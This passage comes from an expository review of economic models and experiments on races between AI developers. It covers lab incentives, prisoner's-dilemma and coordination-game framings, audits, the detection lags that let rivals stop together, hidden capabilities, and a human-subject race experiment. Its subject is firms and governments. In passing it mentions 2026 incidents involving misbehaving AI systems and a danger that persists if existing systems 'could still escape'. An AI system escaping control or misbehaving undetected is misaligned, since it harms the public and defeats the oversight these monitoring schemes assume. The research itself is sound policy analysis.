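| One of three labs slows down | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 20 for the rivals | 57% |
| A common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

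A lab that holds back alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. Its rivals slow down a little, because each gains slightly less from another month's lead when one competitor has nearly dropped out, but their development still carries most of the danger. A lab therefore has a reason to refuse to slow down alone, even if its managers think the race is reckless.

The common rule would have labs devote less than a thousandth of their computing power to research, and they would finish within six years only because the model assumes computing power doubles every six months. A government is more likely to accept the version with a year's delay, which still leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47%. Even the stricter version serves only the labs' own interests, because Gan leaves out the lives and property of everyone else, which would favour going even slower, and customers'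 gains from better AI, which would favour going faster.

### What the figures rest on

Gan's model takes as inputs a race lasting 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which arrived at them by judgement. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and fits κ to match. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to go that fast, and how much slower the same labs would go under a common rule, but it cannot show that competition would make them go that fast.

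Slowing down helps only if safety knowledge grows with time, as the model assumes. Otherwise, delay would only keep people exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Gan sets the rate of growth to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a strict safety regime would reduce the danger from 75% to about 40%.

Gan also runs the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then reduces the danger to 3.8%. Under that rule, labs spend 0.72% of their computing power on research, which by his formula extends the period to about 48 months. A racing lab requires 6.9 times as much benefit from a month's delay as the labs would if they acted together, compared with 33 times in the baseline. In the baseline, removing the contest alone cuts the danger from 75% to 12%, while removing the hazard externality alone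 cuts it to 33%. At 25%, removing the externality helps slightly more than removing the contest. The finding that competition for the prize is the main problem therefore depends on a very high estimate of the danger.

The model does not fit if the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, because no value of κ then makes racing labs choose the assumed 50% share. At 10%, another month's delay reduces the hazard so little that labs would exceed that share even without a prize. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey put the long-run danger at 10%. Gan argues that his figure should be higher than such estimates because it assumes a full-speed race, but his explanation of why labs hurry does not work for anyone who thinks the danger of a full-speed race is only 10%.

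The fit also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that a lab can reduce its exposure by getting through the period quickly. If κ keeps its baseline value, labs facing a 9- or 12-month period put all the computing power they can into research, and the danger is 77% to 79%. With a 36-month period, the danger is 66%. Labs still race in all these cases, but not at the speed Gan assumed.

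### Audits without a limit on speed

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to adopt internal controls and outside audits. Gan finds that such an agreement does not slow the race, because each lab still chooses its own pace and gains as much as before from arriving early.

Audits could still make the race less dangerous by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would offset some of the benefit by racing harder, raising the share spent on research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 4.1%. If audits made safety research more productive, labs would cancel 26% to 34% of the improvement by going faster.

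These figures support audits more than the statement that audits do not slow the race might suggest. A fall of 21 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would justify almost any cost of auditing. But the Accord doesn't oblige anybody to spend five times as much on safety. The labs' response is also suspiciously extreme, because they put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, leaving none for customers. The model allows this because customer revenue does not count towards a lab's payoff, whereas a real company that stopped serving customers would soon run short of money. Real labs may therefore offset less of the benefit.

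The model also leaves out the main way monitoring is supposed to help. Each lab sets its pace at the start and keeps to it, so no discovery along the way can make it stop. In the threshold rule, this means a is zero by assumption. Gan says his model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work, and his result is best read as a warning about audits that nobody acts on.

In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the race without a rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and any lab's advance would raise both progress and danger across the industry. Labs would then choose the same pace as if they had coordinated. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the risk, but the teams in their model learn only how far ahead a rival is, whereas Gan's labs receive the discoveries themselves, which removes the lead. In practice, labs publish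 late and leave much out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Gan's model considers only the danger of losing control of AI, so it does not count the harm that criminals could do with published methods.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. Politicians and executives often describe the AI race this way. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this description is correct.

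Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives A and the other B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

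(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. The left side is then 2.4, and the payoffs to one country are as follows.

| Choices | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival is careful | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| It is careful, its rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

At a cost of 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. At a cost of 4, it does best by copying its rival, so mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable. Economists call this a coordination game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that the beliefs that make a country want to race, above all that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing risks war and loss of control.

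*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of disaster above which building alone is worse than a pause by both sides. If winning is worth W, disaster is worth −D, and a mutual pause is worth nothing, that threshold is W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A LessWrong reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to end ageing might value winning as highly as he fears disaster, which would put the threshold at 50%.

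Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on disputed estimates of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. At that probability, the race is a prisoner's dilemma unless disaster is more than 830 times as bad as winning is good. The worried group puts the chance at 20%, which lowers the threshold to four times. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger alike, but the American government could fear disaster while the Chinese government does not, or the reverse.

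The incentive to race also depends on who is racing. A government that counts the deaths of its citizens may conclude that accelerating would do more harm than good. A company answers mainly to its shareholders, and most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection to it. The same danger could therefore put governments in a coordination game and companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments would then have reason to restrain companies that could not restrain themselves.

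In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more strongly for restraint. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each 2, and racing alone gives 4 to the racer and 0 to its rival. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because haste increases several independent dangers, including nuclear war and misuse of AI by whoever controls it. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. A rival could steal the winner's model, sabotage its data centres, or stay close enough behind to defend itself.

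In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised table, a country that races does just as well as a restrained one if its rival holds back (3 against 3), and better if its rival races (1 against 0). Racing is never the worse choice, so these payoffs alone do not favour restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their case for restraint depends on two further claims they make, that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Any extra benefit from cooperation would turn their table into a coordination game. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

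*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round each country does best by sabotaging its rival.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing believe that AGI is coming soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and that some rivals would use that power very badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty would be unstable because falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. The writer Hunter Ash adds that deterrence would not work as it does with nuclear weapons. A country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them, but those who fear superintelligence think building it is the same as using it, so a country that kept its promise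 not to build it could not retaliate against one that broke the promise. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could even make relations between great powers more stable.

One safety argument for racing is that a careful developer should stay ahead of careless ones and use its lead to do more checks. Amodei's support for limits on chip sales to China follows a similar logic. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this argument. When teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, raising the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. But teams in the model get their lead by chance. A developer that gets ahead by skipping tests has already given up some of the safety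 its lead was meant to provide.

A careful developer that joins a race also makes its rivals hurry. Suppose a careless developer alone would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one 10%. If the careful one joins and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 15%. But if competition adds more than five percentage points to each developer's risk, joining makes a disaster more likely. Nobody has measured that effect, but it is large in Gan's baseline, where the risk rises from 53% to 75% when a third lab joins two others. His labs are all equally careful, so the newcomer adds haste without making a careful winner more likely.

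Abraham and colleagues also rule out the benefit of a careful winner, by assuming that both countries suffer the full harm of the disaster if either accelerates, even when the careful one finishes first. If they instead suffered that harm only when a country that accelerated won, acceleration in the worked example would always be the better choice for a harm below 3, while care would be the better reply even to a racing rival for a harm above 12. A country that believes a careful winner is safer can therefore have reason to stay careful while others race, provided the disaster would be worse than losing the whole prize.

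Supporters of racing also say that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so a slowdown would delay their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers get half as much time with models at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. They add that a race makes it harder to stop when a test gives a bad result, so a developer could have better tests and still be less safe.

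Fear that a rival is racing can start a race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that governments were not yet racing to AGI, citing their modest spending on the most advanced AI and the free movement of researchers between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still find that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, while American leaders increasingly talk as if a race were under way. Companies may still be racing, but this evidence weakens the claim that the United States has no choice but to race.

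If the race between governments is a coordination game, a country that could see its rival holding back would have no reason to accelerate, and reliable monitoring might be enough to keep both careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by accelerating while the other held back, so keeping both careful would require a penalty as well as monitoring. Abraham and colleagues point out that the threat of a penalty works only if countries can detect when a rival breaks its word.

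## Models of monitoring: when watching rivals slows the race

Companies, like countries, would need to know whether their rivals were holding back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how quickly rivals must learn of each other's decisions for such restraint to hold.

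### Stopping before a rival notices

In their model, two firms develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's. Development carries a known risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, and this risk depends only on the more advanced firm's progress. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

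A firm carries on whatever its rival does if the hazard is lower than the rate at which the firm's own progress raises its profit. If the hazard is higher, each firm wants to stop if the other will stop too. The race then ends if firms see each other's decisions immediately, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and do better by stopping as well.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. In their numerical example, taking a year as the unit of time, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at 25% a year. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Their formulas give the following values.

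| What the firms do | Value to a firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both race forever | 1.2 |
| Both stop now | 10 |
| It stops first, and its rival notices after 1 year on average | 4.7 |
| It stops first, and its rival notices after 20 years on average | 1.1 |
| It stops first, and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

With a 20-year lag, a firm whose rival is racing does better to race too, so endless racing sustains itself. The firms could still stop together if each expected the other to do so. With a one-year lag, a firm gains by stopping first, and every equilibrium ends the race. The average lag at which this changes is

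(λ − α + β) / (r × α) = (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years,

where λ is the hazard, α the gain from a firm's own progress, β the loss from its rival's, and r the discount rate.

Fifteen years is far longer than the lags of days to months in the incidents of 2026, although those were delays in noticing misbehaving systems. The critical lag is so long partly because the example assumes that racing is extremely dangerous. At a hazard of 0.55 a year, it falls to six years. Slow detection alone would therefore seldom keep two such firms racing, provided each is sure that the other would stop after seeing it stop.

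Even with fast detection, each firm would rather stop second, because the firm that keeps going gains a small lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. With an average detection lag of one month, stopping second is worth about half a year's profit in the example. Each month that both firms wait costs each of them slightly more than that, so neither has reason to wait long. Fudenberg and Koh show that with fast detection, the expected overshoot past the point where both should have stopped is roughly proportional to the lag.

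The lag also adds danger after the first firm has stopped. If the hazard is λ a month and the lag averages T months, the chance that disaster comes before the news is λT / (1 + λT). At a hazard of 1% a month, that chance is about 1% if the lag averages one month and 10.7% if it averages twelve.

### Doubts about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it learns. They call such a firm "crazy", but a firm whose managers were convinced that the danger was imaginary would behave in the same way. Trust is the probability each firm gives to its rival being rational. With the numbers above and an average lag of two years, there are three zones:

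- Below about 9% trust, no rational firm stops, and disaster is certain in the end.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together, but they may also race forever.
- Above 17%, rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust rises. The chance that two of them do so is at most 71% at 20% trust and 4% at 50%.

Faster detection can do harm when trust is low. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day. Each could carry on until it sees that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. If both wait, neither stops. Faster detection also makes it safer to stop first, but when trust is low, stopping first becomes safe enough only at shorter lags. With trust at about 8%, the firms can stop together if the average detection lag is longer than 2.3 years, and a firm may gain by stopping first if the lag is shorter than about seven months, but at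 lags in between they always race.

In the example, faster detection does this kind of harm only in a narrow range, when trust is between roughly 7% and 12%. If each firm really has an 8% chance of being rational, both are rational less than 1% of the time, so a firm that never stops will almost certainly cause the disaster anyway. The harm is more serious if firms underestimate each other's chance of being rational. Two rational firms with 8% trust could lose their chance to stop together because an evaluator shortened the lag from three years to one.

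High trust doesn't protect anyone from a rival that never stops racing. If each of two firms has a 50% chance of being rational, at least one will race forever in 75% of cases. Monitoring can identify that firm, but somebody also needs the power to stop it.

### Dangers too small to restrain firms

In Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can also slow down, pause and restart. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that people can handle without risk. If the more advanced firm exceeds this safety threshold, both firms face a hazard that lasts until safety research catches up, even if development has paused. Pacing means developing only as fast as the threshold rises.

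Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 12%. Safety research advances half as fast as the firms can, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Each firm's profit then grows by 8% a year if both race and by 4% if both pace. Pacing therefore lowers profit growth by 4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it removes a hazard of at least 4% a year.

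If its rival will race regardless, a leading firm that slows to the safe pace gives up half of its own 20% growth. It gains from slowing only if the hazard is above 10%. The effects of these two cutoffs are as follows:

- Below 4% a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Each can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it accept less.
- Between 4% and 10%, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves.
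- Above 10%, pacing can sustain itself, but a policy of always racing cannot, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while.

In the middle range, both firms prefer joint pacing, but a firm that slows alone may end up worse off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396. That small loss is enough to stop the leader from slowing. Monitoring can help by giving each firm reason to expect that the other will slow down too.

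Below the lower cutoff, monitoring cannot slow the race. The firms in the model count only their own lost profit, which is a tiny part of what an AI catastrophe could destroy. If the hazard is 1 in 1,000 a year and a firm is worth $1 trillion, the firm's expected loss is $1 billion a year, while pacing would cost it about $40 billion in lost growth. The expected loss to the United States is $3.4 trillion a year, using the earlier figure of $3.4 quadrillion for the lives at stake. The $1 trillion halt in the earlier example would be worthwhile for the country, but neither firm would slow down, even if it could see everything its rival was doing.

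Many estimates of the danger fall in this range. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group put it at about 1 in 350 a year, less than a tenth of the 4% cutoff, but the 75% chance over 18 months in Gan's baseline is far above the upper cutoff. In the model, companies therefore have a reason to restrain themselves if disaster is likely and close, but not if it is improbable, which is the case the argument for cheap monitoring is meant to cover.

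Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. Legal liability could push them to do so, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody would collect damages after an extinction. Faster safety research would also help, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. If safety research advanced at 80% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1.6% and 4% a year. Even then, racing would be the only outcome at a danger of 1 in 1,000.

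### Capabilities hidden until release

The argument so far assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival's systems are. In practice, developers have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model by supposing that a new capability stays hidden, and earns nothing, until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, a year of secret full-speed development puts it ahead by half a year's progress.

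The table applies their formula to the same invented growth rates, with a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Hazard per year | Can firms sustain pacing? | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | no | none |
| 4.2% | yes | 7 months |
| 4.5% | yes | 17 months |
| 7% | yes | 9.6 years |
| 12% | yes | no limit |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a hazard of 7%, the threat of a race after discovery would deter a firm from cheating even if discovery took years. At 12%, pacing holds however long discovery takes, but two evenly matched firms can remain stuck in a race, because if only one slows down, the other still pushes the frontier forward.

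Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove the lag by tracking progress inside a company. This supports Amodei's proposal for hazards near the lower cutoff. It also shows why an evaluator who sees only finished products could leave a pact open to cheating.

### Learning that a rival is close

Seeing a rival's capabilities can also make a race worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that give up safety for speed, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In both models, competitors can relax if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn they are close.

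The balance between these effects depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If state i has performance k_i, its chance of winning is

e^(m × k_i) / (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j)).

Performance is capability minus safety, and m measures how much performance determines the winner. At m = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher performance always wins. Armstrong and colleagues used this extreme case when they found that knowing rivals' capabilities often raises the risk.

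Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example with high enmity in which the effect of openness about capabilities depends on m, a measure of how much performance matters relative to luck. Openness is safer than secrecy below about m = 6 and more dangerous above it. A state that gives up all its precautions gains one unit of performance, and at m = 6 a lead of a tenth of a unit gives a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than this, secrecy is more dangerous because weak states that cannot see how far behind they are take risks in the hope of winning.

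They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive as the path becomes clear. Openness about capabilities would then be safest early in a technology's development and most dangerous near the end. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. If developers can predict what more computing power will bring, their race may already be more decisive than one that depends on unexpected discoveries.

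Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when they discovered the mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

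The missile case fits the theory only in part. Under the theory, the Americans should have relaxed after learning in 1961 that they were well ahead, yet by 1965 they had more than a thousand missiles. A missile count is also weak evidence of whether engineers neglected safety. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

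Knowing the gap can also help rivals make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The weaker side can resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement. When the rewards for leadership are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

### What to reveal, and to whom

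An evaluator can report how capable a developer's unreleased models are, whether it is keeping to an agreed pace, or how carefully it handles risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that telling rivals about capabilities can be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that telling them about pace can help, although quicker news can do harm when trust is low. An evaluator could confirm that a developer had stayed below an agreed limit without publishing its test scores. Rivals would still learn something about its position, but much less than from the scores.

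None of these models covers the case where rivals learn only about safety conduct, such as which tests a developer has run or whether it has hidden an incident. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that disclosing safety practices and internal uses of models encourages developers to behave responsibly and helps outsiders spot lapses. Such disclosure seems less likely to make a developer rush than news that a rival is a few weeks ahead. But it could still reveal a weakness, such as a careful developer's plan to spend three months on tests.

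A regulator can receive details that would be dangerous to share with a rival. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can give governments commercially sensitive information at little risk if the government keeps it secure. Reporting to a regulator matters most when the hazard is low. A rival that learns of a 1 in 1,000 danger has no reason to slow down, but a regulator can count the harm to everyone else and order both developers to slow down. Developers therefore need to report their capabilities, pace and safety conduct to the regulator, while rivals may need only confirmation that everyone is obeying the same limit.

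Developers vary widely in how firmly they promise such reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored how firmly companies committed to sharing specific information with peers and governments. Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, while OpenAI scored 10% because it did not specify what it would share. A government may also be in a race itself. If officials learn that a foreign rival is close behind, they may press their own developers to hurry, as the states do in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

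### More firms, mistaken signals and politics

Fudenberg and Koh use two firms in both of their main models, but they argue that the result in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms when every stop is seen immediately. With delays, a larger group is harder to coordinate. If four rivals each take a month on average to notice that a fifth firm has stopped, and their lags are independent, the last one to notice takes about two months on average. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being rational, there is only a 66% chance that all four are.

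The models also assume that everyone knows the hazard and that the signals are never wrong. But estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred. With the growth rates used above, a firm that puts the hazard at 3% a year will race even if its rival puts it at 7% and is willing to pace. False alarms could end a working agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. If an evaluator checked each of two firms every month and wrongly reported a breach in 1% of checks, such a pact would last about four years on average, even if nobody cheated.

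The effect of monitoring also depends on whether the danger ends when development stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping removes the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after development stops, as it might if existing systems could still escape. In that case, a firm weighs the profit from further progress only against the increase in danger that progress would bring. A severe but constant hazard would not make the firm stop, because stopping would not reduce it. An evaluator who showed that today's systems were dangerous might therefore fail to slow the race without also showing that the next systems would be more dangerous.

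The models largely leave out politics. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, pacing can require the leader to wait while its rival catches up. Many American officials would refuse to wait for a Chinese rival. Firms in the models also judge restraint only by their own profits, so the models cannot show whether customers would benefit from an agreement to slow down. A government would have to check that the agreed limits reduced the danger and did not only protect the companies that proposed them.

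## Experiments: people playing a race between speed and safety

People don't always choose what equilibrium models predict, so researchers have also had volunteers play simplified races and recorded their choices. The most direct experiment uses a game that its designers first tried on virtual players.

### A near prize and a distant one

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes two developers racing for a prize B that takes W rounds of safe work to reach. Each round, they also share a smaller income b from their existing products. A developer that plays safe pays a cost c and advances one step. One that plays unsafe pays nothing and advances s steps, so it finishes sooner and takes more of the income. However, it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, with a probability that rises with its share of unsafe moves and reaches p_r if it never plays safe.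 It may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing that round.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers, who tend to copy whoever earns more, to see which behaviour spreads. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

If the prize is near, it dwarfs the income from each round. Two safe developers then earn B/(2W) each per round. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast, so they earn (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), and both would be better off playing safe if

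p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safe play spreads only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and earns the developers the most. Above 78%, safe play spreads without any rule. Between the two, unsafe play spreads even though the developers would all earn more if they all played safe, and Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in this zone. With more than two competitors, this middle zone grows and the safe zone above it disappears.

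Neither threshold depends on the chance of being found out. A developer who is caught loses only one round's income, which is trivial compared with a prize that is close, so a penalty would change behaviour only if it put the prize itself at risk.

If the prize is distant, income from each round matters more and monitoring has a stronger effect, which sometimes leaves developers worse off. In one example, income is 4, the safety cost is 1, speed is 1.5 and the risk of setback is 20%. Without monitoring, unsafe play spreads and each developer earns 1.6 a round. If monitors catch half of all unsafe moves, safe play spreads and each earns 1. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases, and that less monitoring would raise welfare.

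By welfare they mean the developers' average earnings. They also try a version in which a setback hurts the other racers, but they never count customers or bystanders. Their result is a fair argument against applying one rule to every AI product, but it gives little reason to watch frontier developers less, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders and many of these developers believe the prize is near.

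In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues ran the game on networks where a few developers have far more rivals than the rest. Unsafe play became rarer, and they suggest that regulators could influence a whole field through a well-connected minority. But their networks had at least a hundred members, while the frontier race has only a handful.

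### The race as an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game. They recruited 471 volunteers online and analysed data from 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant ran a company in a race against one other participant. In each round, both simultaneously chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps. They could then see each other's move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds and nobody knew when theirs would end.

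Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units. Players who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. The table shows the average earnings, in units, of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

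| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum setback risk is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so speed hardly conflicts with the players' joint interest. At 60% and 90%, the conflict is severe. But a player needs only one unsafe move to beat a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race, that move carries a setback risk of only 10%, even when the maximum is 90%.

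### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants played unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, so a winner who played at the average rate faced a setback risk of about 34% in the 60% version and 51% in the 90% version.

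Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe play rose to 64%. The rise is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that treats the two members of a pair as linked and adjusts for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The researchers also ran the three versions one after another. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version, so differences in who took part may partly explain the rise.

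The data supported neither hypothesis, so the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had done so. For people who had just played safe themselves, one of the fullest regressions gives this effect a coefficient of 0.64, which multiplies the odds of unsafe play by e^0.64, or about 1.9. That would raise an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

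The preregistered regression, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a weaker result. Its coefficient is 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). People probably did respond to their rivals, as they do in other kinds of repeated games, but the size of the response is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the coefficient does not isolate the effect of one unsafe move.

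The evidence for the claim in their paper's title is weaker. Four regressions in their main table include a player's position in the race. Two estimate a single effect of position for all situations, and both suggest that players who were ahead took slightly more risks, though neither estimate is significant. The other two let the effect depend on the players' last moves. In these, players who were behind played unsafe more often after a round in which both had played safe, but the effect is significant in only one regression (p = 0.048, against p = 0.11 in the other). In that regression, the odds of unsafe play after such a round were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead.

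In that regression, among people who had just played unsafe, each step of lead instead raised the odds of another unsafe move by about a fifth. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore too strong, and a more accurate title would have mentioned copying a rival. The idea remains plausible, because earlier experiments with tournaments often found that people gamble more when they are unlikely to win.

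Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which virtual players choose among four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. The model reproduces the broad pattern across the three versions. But they chose the strategies after seeing the data, and the model fits best when its players imitate success weakly and often switch strategies at random, so the fit adds little to the evidence.

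### What the design cannot show

Every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat that rival. No group developed the technology without competition, so the experiment shows how people behave in a race but cannot show that racing makes them less careful, which is the first claim behind calls for monitoring.

A setback also harmed only the reckless player, who lost a few pounds. In an AI catastrophe, strangers would bear most of the harm. People who often risked their own £2 might risk strangers' lives even more readily, or they might be more careful with them. The volunteers had no shareholders, safety staff or reputation to think about, and they could not negotiate or pause. Even the lowest maximum risk, 10%, was far above the small probabilities for which cheap monitoring would be worthwhile.

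No version of the experiment varied monitoring. Players always saw their rival's move as soon as the round ended, yet more than half the moves were unsafe. No evaluator could give real companies such a complete view of each other. The result suggests that seeing a rival clearly is not enough to prevent unsafe moves when neither side can stop the race or punish the other. It doesn't refute Fudenberg and Koh's finding that fast detection can end a race, because the firms in their model could stop for good and shared the danger.

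Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and monitoring, among other measures, to relieve the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. But the main pattern in their results could equally support a warning that an evaluator who tells every developer about a competitor's lapses might spread them, since participants could copy an unsafe move only after seeing it. Reporting a competitor's care might also encourage others to take care. The experiment cannot separate these effects because every participant could see their rival's moves.

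### Role-play games

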